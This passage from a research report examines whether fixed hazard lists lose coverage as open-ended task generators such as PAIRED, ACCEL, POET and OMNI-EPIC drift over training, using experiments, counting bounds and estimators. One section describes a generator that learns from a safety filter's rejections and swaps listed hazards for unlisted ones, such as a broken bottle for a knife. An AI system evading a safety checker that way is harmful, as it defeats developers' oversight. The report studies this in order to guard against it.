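A simple example has two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of the crossbar in one and at the right end in the other, and the learner can't see which maze it is in. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the wrong end. The best it can do is guess, which averages 0, while a policy made for either maze alone would score 1. Its regret, the gap between those two scores, therefore stays at 1 on both mazes. The generator can also produce ordinary mazes, which give a score of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret on them can never exceed 0.9. A generator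 that perfectly maximizes regret ends up alternating between the two T-mazes and never offers an ordinary maze, although the learner can still improve only on the ordinary ones.

This follows from a theorem that was meant as a selling point. Dennis and colleagues proved that if PAIRED reaches an equilibrium, with the adversary and antagonist playing as one team, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can make it. As Beukman and colleagues point out, the adversary's choice of levels also stops changing at equilibrium. In theory, drift under a regret reward comes to an end. (In practice, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.)

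Beukman and colleagues tested the prediction with Prioritized Level Replay, and in most of their experiments they supplied the exact regret, so poor estimates could not explain a failure:

- *T-mazes.* When the generator could choose T-mazes or ordinary mazes, it trained the learner almost entirely on T-mazes, and the learner did badly on ordinary test mazes.
- *Blindfolds.* When the generator could blank out the learner's view, it did so on nearly every level. The learner still solved many of the test mazes, so stagnation in the choice of tasks need not stop all learning.
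- *Levers.* The learner had to pull the one correct lever out of 64, and the generator could reveal or hide the answer. Hidden answers multiplied the reward of 1 or −1 by ten. A guesser then expects about −9.7 where 10 is possible, a regret of 19.7, while a level with a visible answer can never produce more than 2. The generator chose hidden answers almost exclusively, and the learner failed even when the answer was in plain view.
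- *Walking robots.* Some levels asked a robot to walk, and others asked it to guess an action that it had no means of observing. Training concentrated on the guessing levels. A four-legged robot later averaged −50 on the walking test.

The proposed remedy, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), trains in rounds. The first is ordinary regret-based training for a fixed number of steps. ReMiDi then starts a new buffer and excludes any level on which the learner's whole experience would duplicate experience from an earlier buffer. It also updates the policy only in situations that differ from those in the earlier levels, so the learner keeps what it has learned. In theory, each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and cannot raise the worst regret among the rest. With ReMiDi, the four-legged robot averaged 257, and the lever-puller chose correctly whenever it could see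 the answer.

ReMiDi in effect adds a test for familiarity. It rejects levels that repeat what the learner has already experienced, much as the archive does in novelty search. A generator rewarded only for regret needed this test to avoid getting stuck.

It is less clear how often stagnation happens outside such experiments. Beukman and colleagues built their levels to contain irreducible regret, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments grow. When stagnation happens, it counts against the claim about hazard lists. A generator that only alternates between two mazes produces no new hazards, so a list's current coverage stops falling.

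### Mastered tasks that keep coming back

Inaccurate estimates of regret cause a different kind of repetition. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined the positive value loss and MaxMC, another common estimate, which compares the highest return so far on a level with the learner's predictions. They checked which levels each estimate ranked highly among 2,500, spread evenly from those a trained navigation robot always failed to those it always solved. MaxMC had no correlation with how much the robot could still learn from a level, and it rose slightly with the robot's success rate. The positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it prioritized solved levels alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the learner's predictions are the cause, since a robot that sees only part of its surroundings predicts its rewards badly.

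This weakens the first premise even for systems whose stated objective satisfies it. True regret falls to zero once the learner masters a task, but the code's estimate of regret may not, and the learner then spends much of its training on tasks it can already do.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed replacing regret with learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate. The score is 0.25 for a level the learner solves half the time, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 0% or 100%. With the default settings, their method, Sampling For Learnability, tries the learner on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and repeats this after every 50 rounds of training. It outperformed Prioritized Level Replay in all four test worlds, although most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also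 used learnability. *TRACED* (2025) kept regret but improved the estimate, partly by measuring how badly the learner predicts what its environment will do next.

Learnability removes the reward for mastered tasks more reliably than the old estimates do, but it leaves other sources of repetition in place. By default, half of each training batch in Sampling For Learnability still consists of random levels, whatever the learner's skill. The score also wouldn't free a generator from the T-mazes. A learner that guesses left or right at random succeeds half the time, which earns the maximum of 0.25. (It would rescue the lever game, where a success rate of one in 64 scores only 0.015.)

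Forgetting can bring back old tasks even when the regret estimate is exact. If practice on task B lets the protagonist's score on task A slip from 0.85 to 0.4, regret on A rises to 0.5, and the generator again gets more reward for A than for B. Prioritized Level Replay revisits old levels by design, since it chooses levels partly by how long ago the learner last trained on them. Beukman and colleagues suggest periodic practice on earlier buffers as a practical way to preserve skills. A run with a lot of forgetting or deliberate review keeps returning to the kinds of task it started with, which a list written before training is most likely to describe well.

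### Loss of variety

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it gets no reward until it has made a long series of choices, which in the maze world means setting more than 169 parameters. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary often settled early on a small range of designs. Its mazes became sparser as training continued, whereas Dennis and colleagues had reported that they grew more complex.

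A car-racing experiment failed differently. The protagonist fell behind early and never recovered, while the antagonist drove well even on very simple tracks. Simple tracks therefore produced high regret, and after about two million steps the adversary's tracks became much simpler. After five million, the protagonist still could not get round a plain circular track. Unlike the T-mazes, these tracks contained something to learn, and the antagonist had learned it from the same data. The protagonist's failure to improve was enough to keep the adversary producing simple tracks.

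Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies: an entropy bonus, which rewards the networks for keeping their choices spread out, and behavioural cloning, which trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. After training on mazes with at most 25 blocks, the original PAIRED averaged a 24% solve rate across twelve test mazes. The entropy bonus raised this to 45%, and the bonus with cloning raised it to 59%, but cloning alone lowered it to 18%. In car racing, the combination also produced tracks with sharper turns.

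An entropy bonus encourages variety but doesn't take into account which levels the generator has already produced. An adversary that drew from the same wide range of mazes every day would still receive the full bonus. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, added a term that rewards differences from past training. Their method, CENIE, fits a statistical model to the situations and actions in the learner's recent training. It gives a new level a higher novelty score when the learner's experience on that level is less probable under the model. It then chooses levels by a weighted mix of this score and regret.

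Teoh and colleagues compared ACCEL and Prioritized Level Replay with and without a novelty term on the two-legged walker from POET. They projected everything the learner had encountered onto a plane, divided the plane into cells and counted how many each method had reached. With regret alone, ACCEL reached 42.5% of the cells and Prioritized Level Replay reached 43.4%. Adding the novelty term raised these figures to 47.6% and 55.3%. Teoh and colleagues also observed that plain ACCEL stayed in a "comfort zone" of easy to moderate levels, although Parker-Holder and colleagues had seen increasingly difficult levels in their own runs. The cell counts depend on the projection and measure the learner's experience instead of the tasks, so they only roughly indicate the size of the effect. They suggest that regret alone leaves reachable parts of the task space unexplored and that adding a novelty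 term helps explore some of them.

### Language-model teachers

Developers who train language models on self-generated problems have run into the same loss of variety. Typically, a proposer writes problems at the edge of what a solver can do, and a single model may play both roles. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. *OpenSIR* (2025) found that without a reward for diversity, the generated mathematics problems clustered in a few narrow areas and repeated similar types. Adding the reward spread the problems beyond the areas that two standard problem sets cover.

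Many of these systems explicitly penalize repetition because a reward for difficulty alone often failed to keep the tasks varied. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero rewards its question-writer when the solver is uncertain and subtracts a penalty for repeated questions, and Agent0 does the same while also rewarding tool use. *R-Diverse* (2026) bases its penalty on a memory of earlier problems. The first premise holds directly for such systems, as it does for POET, but the reason they need penalties is less favourable to the claim.

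*SPADE*, whose environment designer is a language model, keeps regret but replaces the antagonist with a hint. The designer attaches a hint, such as a partial solution, to each task, and the learner attempts the task with and without it. The designer's reward is the learner's return with the hint minus its return without it, so returns of 0.8 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.5. A hint can contain knowledge that the learner lacks, so in principle this reward could lead the designer to tasks like the key mazes, which PAIRED missed because neither of its agents had the skill to solve them.

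### The limits of the designer's parameters

Part of the claim therefore holds for PAIRED and ACCEL. Their rewards tend to move training away from tasks the learner has mastered, though stagnation, forgetting and bad estimates can interfere. But their generators can only vary parameters that a designer chose beforehand, so they never produce a hazard that those parameters can't express, however much regret it would generate. In the car-racing world, for example, the generator draws each track as a curve with 12 control points. Teoh and colleagues tested their drivers on 20 tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits, which no such curve can reproduce.

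SPADE keeps the regret reward but drops this boundary, because its designer writes code instead of filling in parameters. Some developers restrict what the code can do. *Environment Duels* (2026) has language models write text games with hints, under written instructions that forbid files, networking, subprocesses and any game whose behaviour depends on the hint. The last rule blocks a trick much like that of the PAIRED adversary that treated its two agents differently. The other rules limit what the program can do to the computer it runs on, but not what the game is about, so a game in which the player has to talk a clerk into giving up a password would comply with all the rules.

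## How a fixed list loses coverage: the formal argument

The rewards described so far push a generator away from tasks it has already made or that the learner has already mastered. They do not determine whether the next tasks will match a hazard list. Two published definitions, one of novelty and one of safety over time, are closely related to that question, but a generator could satisfy both without its hazard list losing coverage. A simple counting argument gives a stronger reason to expect that loss, but it assumes the list's entries are narrow.

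### Novelty to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its outputs both novel and learnable. The observer can be a person or a program. After seeing the first $t$ outputs, the observer predicts output number $T$, and the loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel if

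$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In other words, if the observer stops learning at any point, then for every later output there is a still later one that this observer finds harder to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so a longer history always makes a given output easier to predict. A television that shows random static stops being novel once the observer has learned all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because the old channels give no clue to the next one.

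People who write a hazard list before training are observers whose learning stops at $t=0$. If the generator is novel to them, they will find its tasks harder and harder to predict. An unpredictable task can still match an entry on the list, so this doesn't prove that the list must fail. For example, nobody would predict a task in which the R2D2 robot carries a sabre across a moving bridge, but the sample list's entry on sharp objects covers it.

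The definition also doesn't specify how often surprises must occur. A generator could produce one record-breaking surprise per million tasks, fill the rest of the run with familiar hazards such as kitchen knives, and still count as novel, even though the list would match nearly every task. The surprises may also be harmless. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, whose successive strategies kept surprising expert Go players but couldn't hurt anyone.

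Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that "novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage", by which they mean thorough exploration of a problem. Their evidence also comes from Go, where researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. A task generator could likewise keep producing novel tasks for a whole run and never reach some obvious hazard, whether or not it is on the fixed list.

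This kind of novelty also differs from the novelty score. Hughes and colleagues note that their version is not necessarily connected to distance. A generator that makes each bridge ten metres longer than the last always moves the same distance from its archive, but an observer would soon see the pattern.

### Safety judgements that expire

Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and add a measure of harm. Let $h(A)\ge 0$ be the harm associated with an output $A$, and let $O_t$ stand for what the observer knows after $t$ outputs. The estimated risk of a later output is

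$$R_t(A_{t'})=\mathbb{E}\big[h(A_{t'})\mid O_t\big]$$

and the output counts as acceptably safe if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. A safety judgement made at time $t$ fails if, for some $t<t'<t^*$,

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\tau$$

Suppose the risk threshold is 0.1, the next task has an estimated risk of 0.02, and the thousandth has an estimated risk of 0.4. A developer who approved the whole run after examining only the next task would have approved a task whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold.

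The condition only defines a failure. Whether it ever holds depends on $h$, and nothing in the definitions of novelty and learnability connects surprise with harm. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that a parallel condition for alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

The formula also has an awkward feature. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time $t$, so the condition only picks up risks that the observer could already foresee. If nobody has thought of a hazard, its estimated risk at time $t$ is low and the condition does not hold. Sheth and colleagues evidently have the wider problem in mind, since they write of early outputs that stop being representative of later ones. For a hazard list, the case that matters is

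$$R_t(A_{t^*})\le\tau<R_{t^*}(A_{t^*})$$

In this case, a task looks safe to the people who wrote the list but dangerous to someone who has watched the run up to that point. Learnability makes this plausible, because an observer who has seen more of the run predicts each task better. We can't infer from learnability how often this happens.

### A limit on what narrow entries can match

The bound below quantifies coverage, which neither definition does. We derived it for this report, using a counting argument from *Desperately Searching for Something* (Bowman and Grindrod, 2022), a mathematical study of how search archives fill up.

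1. A generator admits a task to its archive only if the task lies at least a distance $e$ from every task already there. It never deletes anything.
2. Take every task that any entry on the hazard list would match. Let $N$ be the largest number of these tasks that could sit in the archive together, with each pair at least $e$ apart.
3. All admitted tasks are at least $e$ apart, including the ones that match the list. The list can therefore match at most $N$ admissions, however long the run lasts.
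4. After $n$ hazardous admissions, cumulative coverage is at most

$$C(n)\le\frac{N}{n}$$

If the listed region has room for 50 tasks, the list can match at most half of the first 100 hazardous admissions and at most a tenth of the first 500. When $n$ is at most $N$, the bound is 100% or more, so it doesn't limit coverage.

Bowman and Grindrod's example shows how to count the room. Their search space is the set of all 65,536 strings of 16 zeros and ones, and the distance between two strings is the number of places in which they differ. Suppose admitted strings must differ in at least five places. Around each admitted string, take the group of strings that differ from it in two places or fewer. These groups cannot overlap, because a string that belonged to two of them would put their centres at most four places apart. Each group contains 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 strings, so the archive can hold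 at most 65,536/137, or 478. (A caption in their paper gives the minimum distance as four, at which the groups can overlap. Their formal definition of a packing requires more than four, which makes the count sound.)

The same count works for a hazard list. Suppose every string beginning with 1 is hazardous and the list's only entry covers strings beginning with 1111. The listed strings have 12 free digits, so there are 4,096 of them. Within this set each group contains 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 strings, so at most 51 listed strings can be admitted. If a run admits 102 hazardous strings, the entry matches at most half of them. If it admits 204, the entry matches at most a quarter.

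Real systems meet the first assumption to different degrees. In many versions of novelty search, a candidate's mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours must exceed a threshold, and Bowman and Grindrod point out that this average can admit tasks that are closer together than the packing allows. We can still prove a weaker bound by dividing the listed region into cells so small that any two tasks in a cell are closer than the threshold. Once a cell holds $k$ archived tasks, the next candidate from that cell has $k$ neighbours within the threshold, so its mean distance is below the threshold and the archive rejects it. A listed region of ten cells can therefore supply at most $10k$ admissions, which is 150 when $k=15$.

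POET ranks courses by novelty but sets no minimum distance, so it can admit a near-repeat when few courses in the batch are novel. OMNI-EPIC uses a language model instead of a fixed distance to select tasks, so the bound holds for it only loosely. The bound doesn't apply to ACCEL, which stores near-copies on purpose.

Hazards must also keep appearing outside the list, or $n$ stops growing. A generator in regret stagnation, for instance, keeps producing the same two mazes. Growth also stops if the task space can hold only $M$ hazardous tasks. The bound then never falls below $N/M$, and coverage stops changing when the archive is full. Bowman and Grindrod observed that the last few admissions in a finite space become increasingly hard to find, so most of the fall would come early. Hughes and colleagues report that even AdA, an agent trained in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion task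 variants, stopped showing much novelty after about a month, partly because the tasks were not rich enough. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to run out of novelty as well, once its walkers can cross every terrain it can express.

The most demanding condition is that entries are narrow. Suppose an entry fixes one feature of a task and leaves $d$ others free, each of which can take ten values at least $e$ apart. The entry can then match at least $10^d$ admissions, which is 1,000 with three free features and a million with six. With six, the bound does not limit the list's coverage until the millionth hazardous admission. An entry such as "anything sharp" leaves almost every other feature of the task free, and in an unlimited task space it could match infinitely many tasks, in which case the bound would not apply to it.

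High dimensions help the bound a little, because archives rarely fill the space. In six dimensions, Bowman and Grindrod's randomly grown archive filled about 0.5% of the volume, while the best possible arrangement fills 37%. A listed region would then receive far fewer admissions than its theoretical maximum. But unlisted regions would be just as sparsely filled, and coverage depends on the ratio between the two.

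### A hundred kinds of hazard

Suppose a task space contains 100 kinds of hazardous task, the list names 20 of them, and the generator admits each kind once. The listed kinds turn up early because the people who wrote the list were thinking about tasks like the first ones generated.

| Hazardous admissions so far | Listed kinds among them | Cumulative coverage | Current coverage since the previous row | Bound $N/n$ |
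|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18 | 72% | 72% | 80% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

By the fiftieth admission, the generator has produced every hazard on the list, and none of the last 50 hazards matches an entry. Coverage ends at 20%, the lowest value the size of the task space allows.

Coverage shrinks in this example because the listed kinds arrive early. If the 100 kinds came in random order, the list would match about 5 of the first 25, 10 of the first 50 and 20 of the full 100, so coverage would stay around 20%. The list would be just as inadequate, but a developer could discover the problem in the first week. The claim that coverage shrinks therefore needs the further assumption that the list fits the start of a run better than the rest of it. This is likely when people write the list after looking at the starting tasks, and less likely when they copy it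 from a general policy on dangerous activities.

For comparison, suppose a generator has no archive and always draws its hazards from the same distribution, with 90% of them from listed kinds. The list's expected coverage is 90% after both 25 hazards and 25,000, so a longer run alone does not reduce it.

Suppose the second generator now has an archive that admits each kind once. Its proposals don't change: 4.5% of the hazardous ones belong to each listed kind and 0.125% to each unlisted kind. A kind with probability $p$ has appeared at least once in $m$ proposals with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. After 100 hazardous proposals, the archive should contain about 19.8 listed kinds and 9.4 unlisted ones, for a cumulative coverage of 68%. After 1,000, it should contain all 20 listed kinds and about 57 unlisted ones, for a coverage of 26%. Coverage falls even though the list still matches 90% of hazardous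 proposals, because nearly all the later proposals of listed kinds are repeats, which the archive doesn't admit.

So coverage can fall even if the proposer never changes, and a developer could measure 90% coverage on raw proposals when coverage of the new tasks reaching the learner is close to zero. Novel tasks tend to be rare among proposals, and list writers are most likely to have missed rare hazards.

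### Combinations of harmless parts

Many generators make new tasks by combining old ones, as OMNI-EPIC did when it put gaps and moving segments into the same bridge. Thirty elements, such as objects, actions and settings, give 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four. A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination would need a little over seven hours for the pairs, about 68 hours for the triples and about 457 hours for the sets of four.

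A list does not need a separate entry for every combination, though. An entry against knives covers all 29 pairs and 406 triples that contain a knife. A list misses a combination only when the danger comes from the combination itself. Bleach and an acidic cleaner are both ordinary household products, but together they release chlorine gas. When the robot pushes a box in front of an occupied room's only door, the hazard depends on the box, the door and the person together. Blocking the door of an empty room is only a nuisance, and a person in a room with a clear door is fine.

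The loss of coverage depends on how many hazards are new at each level. Suppose that four pairs are hazardous, that they have no elements in common and that the list names all four. The list then covers 100% of hazardous pairs. Each listed pair also appears in 28 triples, so the list correctly flags 112 triples even if nobody considered triples when writing it. If 1% of the other 3,948 triples are dangerous only when all three elements are combined, the list misses about 39 hazards, and its coverage of hazardous triples is 74%. This loss is much smaller than the increase from 435 pairs to 4,060 triples suggests. A checker that flagged only the exact pairs on the list would miss every hazardous triple.

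Combining parts also lets a generator keep producing new tasks from a bounded set. The hundred-kind example ends after 100 admissions, but a generator that can add one more element to any task won't run out of new combinations for a very long time. A reviewer can't anticipate those combinations by checking the parts one at a time.

### What a filter leaves behind

The argument so far has used the list only to measure coverage, but in practice developers also use it to reject tasks, which changes the set of tasks left to measure. Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 tasks, of which 90 are listed hazards and 10 are unlisted hazards. A perfect filter removes the 90, and the learner still trains on the other 10 hazards. None of those match an entry, so coverage of the admitted tasks is zero on the first day, even though the list has prevented 90% of the hazards. When a filter is active, coverage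 should therefore be measured on novel proposals before they are filtered.

The bound also depends on whether rejected tasks go into the archive. It assumes that listed tasks do, so that each one makes the next less novel. If the safety filter discards them without a record, a listed task never becomes familiar. The generator can then propose the same knife trick in every cycle and have it rejected each time, which wastes computation but keeps the generator on hazards that the list covers. To stop the waste, developers could archive the rejections. The generator would then treat the listed hazards as familiar and propose other tasks, and the bound would apply to every new task it proposes.

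A generator that learns from rejection shifts its output further away from the listed hazards. Suppose the generator starts with the mix above of 90 listed hazards, 10 unlisted hazards and 900 harmless tasks, and each round of training halves the weight of listed hazards and leaves all other weights alone. After five rounds, every 1,000 proposals contain about 3 listed hazards and 11 unlisted ones. Coverage drops from 90% to 22%, but total hazards also drop from 100 to 14 per 1,000 proposals, so coverage fell mostly because the filter worked.

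The outcome is worse if the generator replaces listed hazards with similar unlisted ones. If half of the 87 displaced proposals became unlisted hazards, there would be about 54 unlisted hazards in every 1,000 instead of 10. For example, if the checker looks for the word "knife", a language model rewriting a rejected task might swap the knife for a broken bottle. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what the generator's other rewards favour, so it can't be calculated from these figures alone. A falling percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the number of unlisted hazards.

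### Where a novelty-seeking search ends up

*Novelty search*, a theoretical paper on the algorithm of that name, argues that over a long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, sampling equal areas equally often rather than continuing to move outwards. The paper checks this model against one classic experiment. The result would be useful because a programmer can vary a robot's controller directly but has no direct way to pick a behaviour at random.

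*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that novelty search in a bounded space first pushes individuals into unexplored areas and then, once it has reached the boundaries, back into explored ones. The suggested reason is that explored areas are never equally crowded, so the emptier ones still score higher.

If task generators behave in the same way, the list's fate depends on a single ratio. Under uniform sampling, current coverage tends towards the share of the hazardous region that the list covers:

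$$c_t\;\to\;\frac{\text{volume of listed hazards}}{\text{volume of all hazards}}$$

If the ratio is 20%, a list that matched 90% of hazards at the start would end up matching 20%. A list that matched 5% at the start, because the starting tasks were far from the hazards on it, would rise to 20%. The theory therefore predicts that coverage converges to this ratio, and declines only if it starts above it.

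This differs from the hundred-kind example, where the archive permanently barred repeats, so current coverage stayed at zero once the listed hazards ran out. In ordinary novelty search, a repeat gets a low score but isn't barred. Late in a run everything scores low, so a listed hazard that has been explored only a little can be selected again.

Applying this theory to tasks requires caution, because it concerns behaviours in an unchanging environment, and the spread is even only across the features that the designer chose to record. The even spread also seems to depend on a good memory. *BR-NS* (2021) notes that earlier versions of novelty search without an archive appeared to explore less reliably and less uniformly. Bowman and Grindrod have the opposite reservation and think a search with a memory should do better than uniform random sampling.

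The search can also stop spreading. In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) ran a simplified novelty search on points with five coordinates and no limits on their values. A point entered the archive if its mean distance to its three nearest neighbours was above a threshold. Wiegand ran the search 50 times at each of seven population sizes, for 500 generations per run. At every size, the archive stopped spreading outward within the 500 generations but kept admitting points inside the region it already occupied. A version that bred directly from the archive, without a separate population, took longer to stop spreading.

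This result counts against the claim that fixed lists lose coverage, because it removes the usual reason to expect endless new hazards from an unlimited space. The generator can meet its novelty threshold by filling gaps between old tasks, and a list that covers the hazards in that region well will continue to cover them. However, Wiegand's search was deliberately simple and had no learner whose progress might lead to tasks outside that region.

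As an archive grows, a smaller fraction of it lies at the edge, so a randomly chosen parent is less likely to produce something outside it. Wiegand suggested breeding from the edge, and Bowman and Grindrod did so with little computation by choosing parents from the most recent additions. In their two-dimensional tests, the archive then grew much faster for the same number of attempts. When the bias towards recent parents was strong, the archive also had holes in the middle and drifted in one direction. POET has some of this bias because it retires its oldest courses and breeds only from active ones. A generator that drifts like this leaves the neighbourhood of its starting tasks sooner than a uniform sampler would, and whether it produces listed or unlisted hazards depends on the direction of the drift.

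### Estimating what remains unlisted

None of this tells a developer how many hazards a particular list has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they failed to see. Good–Turing estimation, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers part of it with a very short formula. If $m$ observations include $f_1$ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

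$$P(\text{next observation is a new kind})\approx\frac{f_1}{m}$$

If many kinds have been seen only once, plenty of other rare kinds probably haven't been seen yet. The survey is probably nearly complete if every kind found so far has turned up several times.

The fixed generator from the hundred-kind example is a good test of the formula because the true chance is known. After 100 hazardous proposals, about 9.8 kinds should have appeared exactly once, so the formula gives a 9.8% chance that the next hazardous proposal is of an unseen kind. The true chance is 9.7%, nearly all of it from unlisted kinds. A reviewer could make this estimate without knowing how many kinds exist.

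The same formula fails completely on the archive. By this point the archive holds about 29 kinds, each recorded only once because the novelty check rejects repeats. The formula therefore puts the share of hazardous proposals that are of new kinds at 29/29, or 100%, although about nine in ten are of familiar kinds. The estimate would still be 100% after the archive had collected all 100 kinds. Because the formula relies on the repeats that the novelty check removes, a developer has to apply the formula to the raw proposals.

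Even then, the formula assumes independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. A generator like OMNI-EPIC breaks this assumption because the archive feeds into each prompt and changes later proposals. One workaround is to pause the run, freeze the archive and the generator, draw several hundred proposals, and have people label the hazardous ones without using the list. The resulting estimate describes the generator in that state and may be out of date a week later. If the uniform-sampling theory holds, estimates made towards the end of a run should stay accurate for longer, because the distribution has settled by then.

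The formula estimates how likely a new kind is, which is easier than estimating how many kinds are missing. A common estimator of the number missing, due to the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound of about $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. In the same example, $f_2$ is about 2.7, so the estimate is at least 17 unseen kinds, while the real number is about 71. Most of the missing kinds are so rare that 100 proposals contain almost no evidence of them, but an archive that rewards novelty will still steer the search toward them.

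Both estimates also depend on what reviewers count as one kind of hazard. If they treat a bread knife and a carving knife as separate hazards, they will record more one-off sightings and conclude that more remains unseen. When reviewers are checking a hazard list, it makes sense to count everything a single entry would cover as one kind, so they have to agree on how broadly to read the entries before counting.

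## Experiments on how far generated tasks move from their starting point

A generator can lose reward for familiar tasks without its output changing much, so the second premise needs evidence from runs. OMNI-EPIC, Enhanced POET, PAIRED and ACCEL all tracked what their generators produced over time. Their results show that tasks usually move away from the starting point, at least for a while. But the experiments measured variety or difficulty rather than counting hazardous tasks, and a list's coverage doesn't depend on either measure in any simple way.

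### Two hundred tasks from three seeds

Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 iterations without training a robot. Training on every task takes a long time, so they recorded each generated task as solved, a shortcut they call simulated learning. The archive started with the gapped bridge, the stairs and the ball between two goalposts.

In those three tasks, only the robot and the ball it kicks move. Later tasks had platforms that slid sideways or up and down, moving obstacles, and buttons and levers that changed the scene. The researchers turned each task's description and code into an embedding and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. Ball-kicking tasks filled one corner. Ball games with moving targets or obstacles were nearby, followed by tasks about pushing or delivering objects into containers. Tasks about crossing platforms and rough ground were in another corner.

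Someone writing a hazard list from the three starting tasks would easily think of falls, because of the bridge and the stairs, and might also think of a ball hitting a bystander. A person caught between a moving platform and a wall would be harder to think of, since nothing in the starting tasks could trap anyone. The sample list for the R2D2 robot has no entry for this hazard.

A task's distance from the starting tasks doesn't show that it is hazardous, so many of the 200 tasks may not have been. In one task that Faldor and colleagues describe, ten-kilogram logs come at the robot at five metres a second while it crosses a bridge, and the attempt ends if one hits it. This is far from the starting tasks, but the robot learns to dodge, which is harmless in most settings.

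The generator also repeatedly produced variations on some ideas. One cluster of tasks involves fetching something and bringing it back. Task 24 takes place in connected rooms with a five-minute limit, task 27 on two levels joined by a ramp with a three-minute limit, and task 90 outdoors, while task 102 uses several objects instead of one. Faldor and colleagues see these variations as useful because practice in many settings may make a robot more adaptable. For a hazard list, though, they are nearly one task, since an entry that covered task 24 would probably also cover task 102.

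Recording every task as solved probably let the run move further from its starting point than it would have if the robot had to learn each task. In the construction-site task, the robot must pick up 15 pieces of debris one at a time, but the R2D2 has no way to grip anything. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, so the robot would have to push all 15 into the right bins with its body. Under simulated learning, the task counted as a success that later tasks could build on. With real training, it might well have entered the archive as a failure, and the generator might then have avoided similar tasks.

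Distance from the three seeds is also a poor measure of whether a task is new to people. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of OMNI-EPIC's environments, but they can't rule out that some are similar to ones in its language model's training data. A list written by someone with long experience of robot accidents might cover such tasks well, even if a list based on the seeds would not.

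### Counting occupied cells

Faldor and colleagues compared versions of the system by reducing each task's embedding to two numbers, laying a grid over the resulting map (50 divisions per side in the main comparison) and counting the cells each run reached. They call this measure cell coverage, and it is unrelated to a hazard list's coverage. The full system reached more cells than either a version without the archive or one that kept it but dropped both the request for interesting tasks and the later interestingness check. They ran each version three times with simulated learning, and the ranking was the same at other grid sizes.

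Faldor and colleagues report p < 0.05 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two groups. An exact test on three runs per version can't give a value that low. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if all three full runs beat all three runs of a control, p is 0.05 one-sided or 0.1 two-sided. They presumably used an approximation, or more data than three final counts per version. The ranking is believable, but three runs are weak evidence for it.

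A rising cell count alone doesn't show drift. A generator that always picks at random from the same 100 equally likely cells would reach about 63 of them in its first 100 tasks and about 87 in its first 200, even though the distribution never changes. The control without the archive makes the experiment more informative because it has the same language model but no memory of earlier tasks. The gap between the two versions suggests that the archive pushes the generator into parts of the map that it would otherwise reach slowly or not at all.

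A cell's position on the map is a poor guide to how dangerous its tasks are. Pushing a box onto a target and pushing it in front of an occupied room's only door could easily land in the same cell, because the method reduces each task's long description and page of code to two numbers. Two harmless tasks, such as a ball game and an obstacle course, can also be far apart.

### Runs in which the robot trained

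Faldor and colleagues also ran each version five times with real training. In the run they describe most fully, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one more as uninteresting.

After a failure, the generator sometimes produced an easier version of the same task. Task 12 was a terrain with obstacles that the robot could not get through, and task 13 had the same objective with fewer obstacles. Tasks 18 and 19 are almost identical, even though the run had only 23 tasks and the prompt asked for something new. Both place a five-kilogram cube, two metres across, on a flat square 50 metres wide and reward the robot for pushing it into a target zone with a three-metre radius. According to the descriptions, the robot starts from a fixed position in one and a random position in the other, and only task 18 ends when the cube arrives.

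The researchers measured progress with an adapted version of ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, which Wang and colleagues had introduced with Enhanced POET. ANNECS counts a task if it is neither too hard nor too easy when created and the system later solves it. The adapted version, ANNECS-OMNI, also requires a language model to judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. The full system scored higher than both controls, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. Each system had five runs, which is enough for an exact test to give a p-value well below 0.05, unlike in the three-run comparison.

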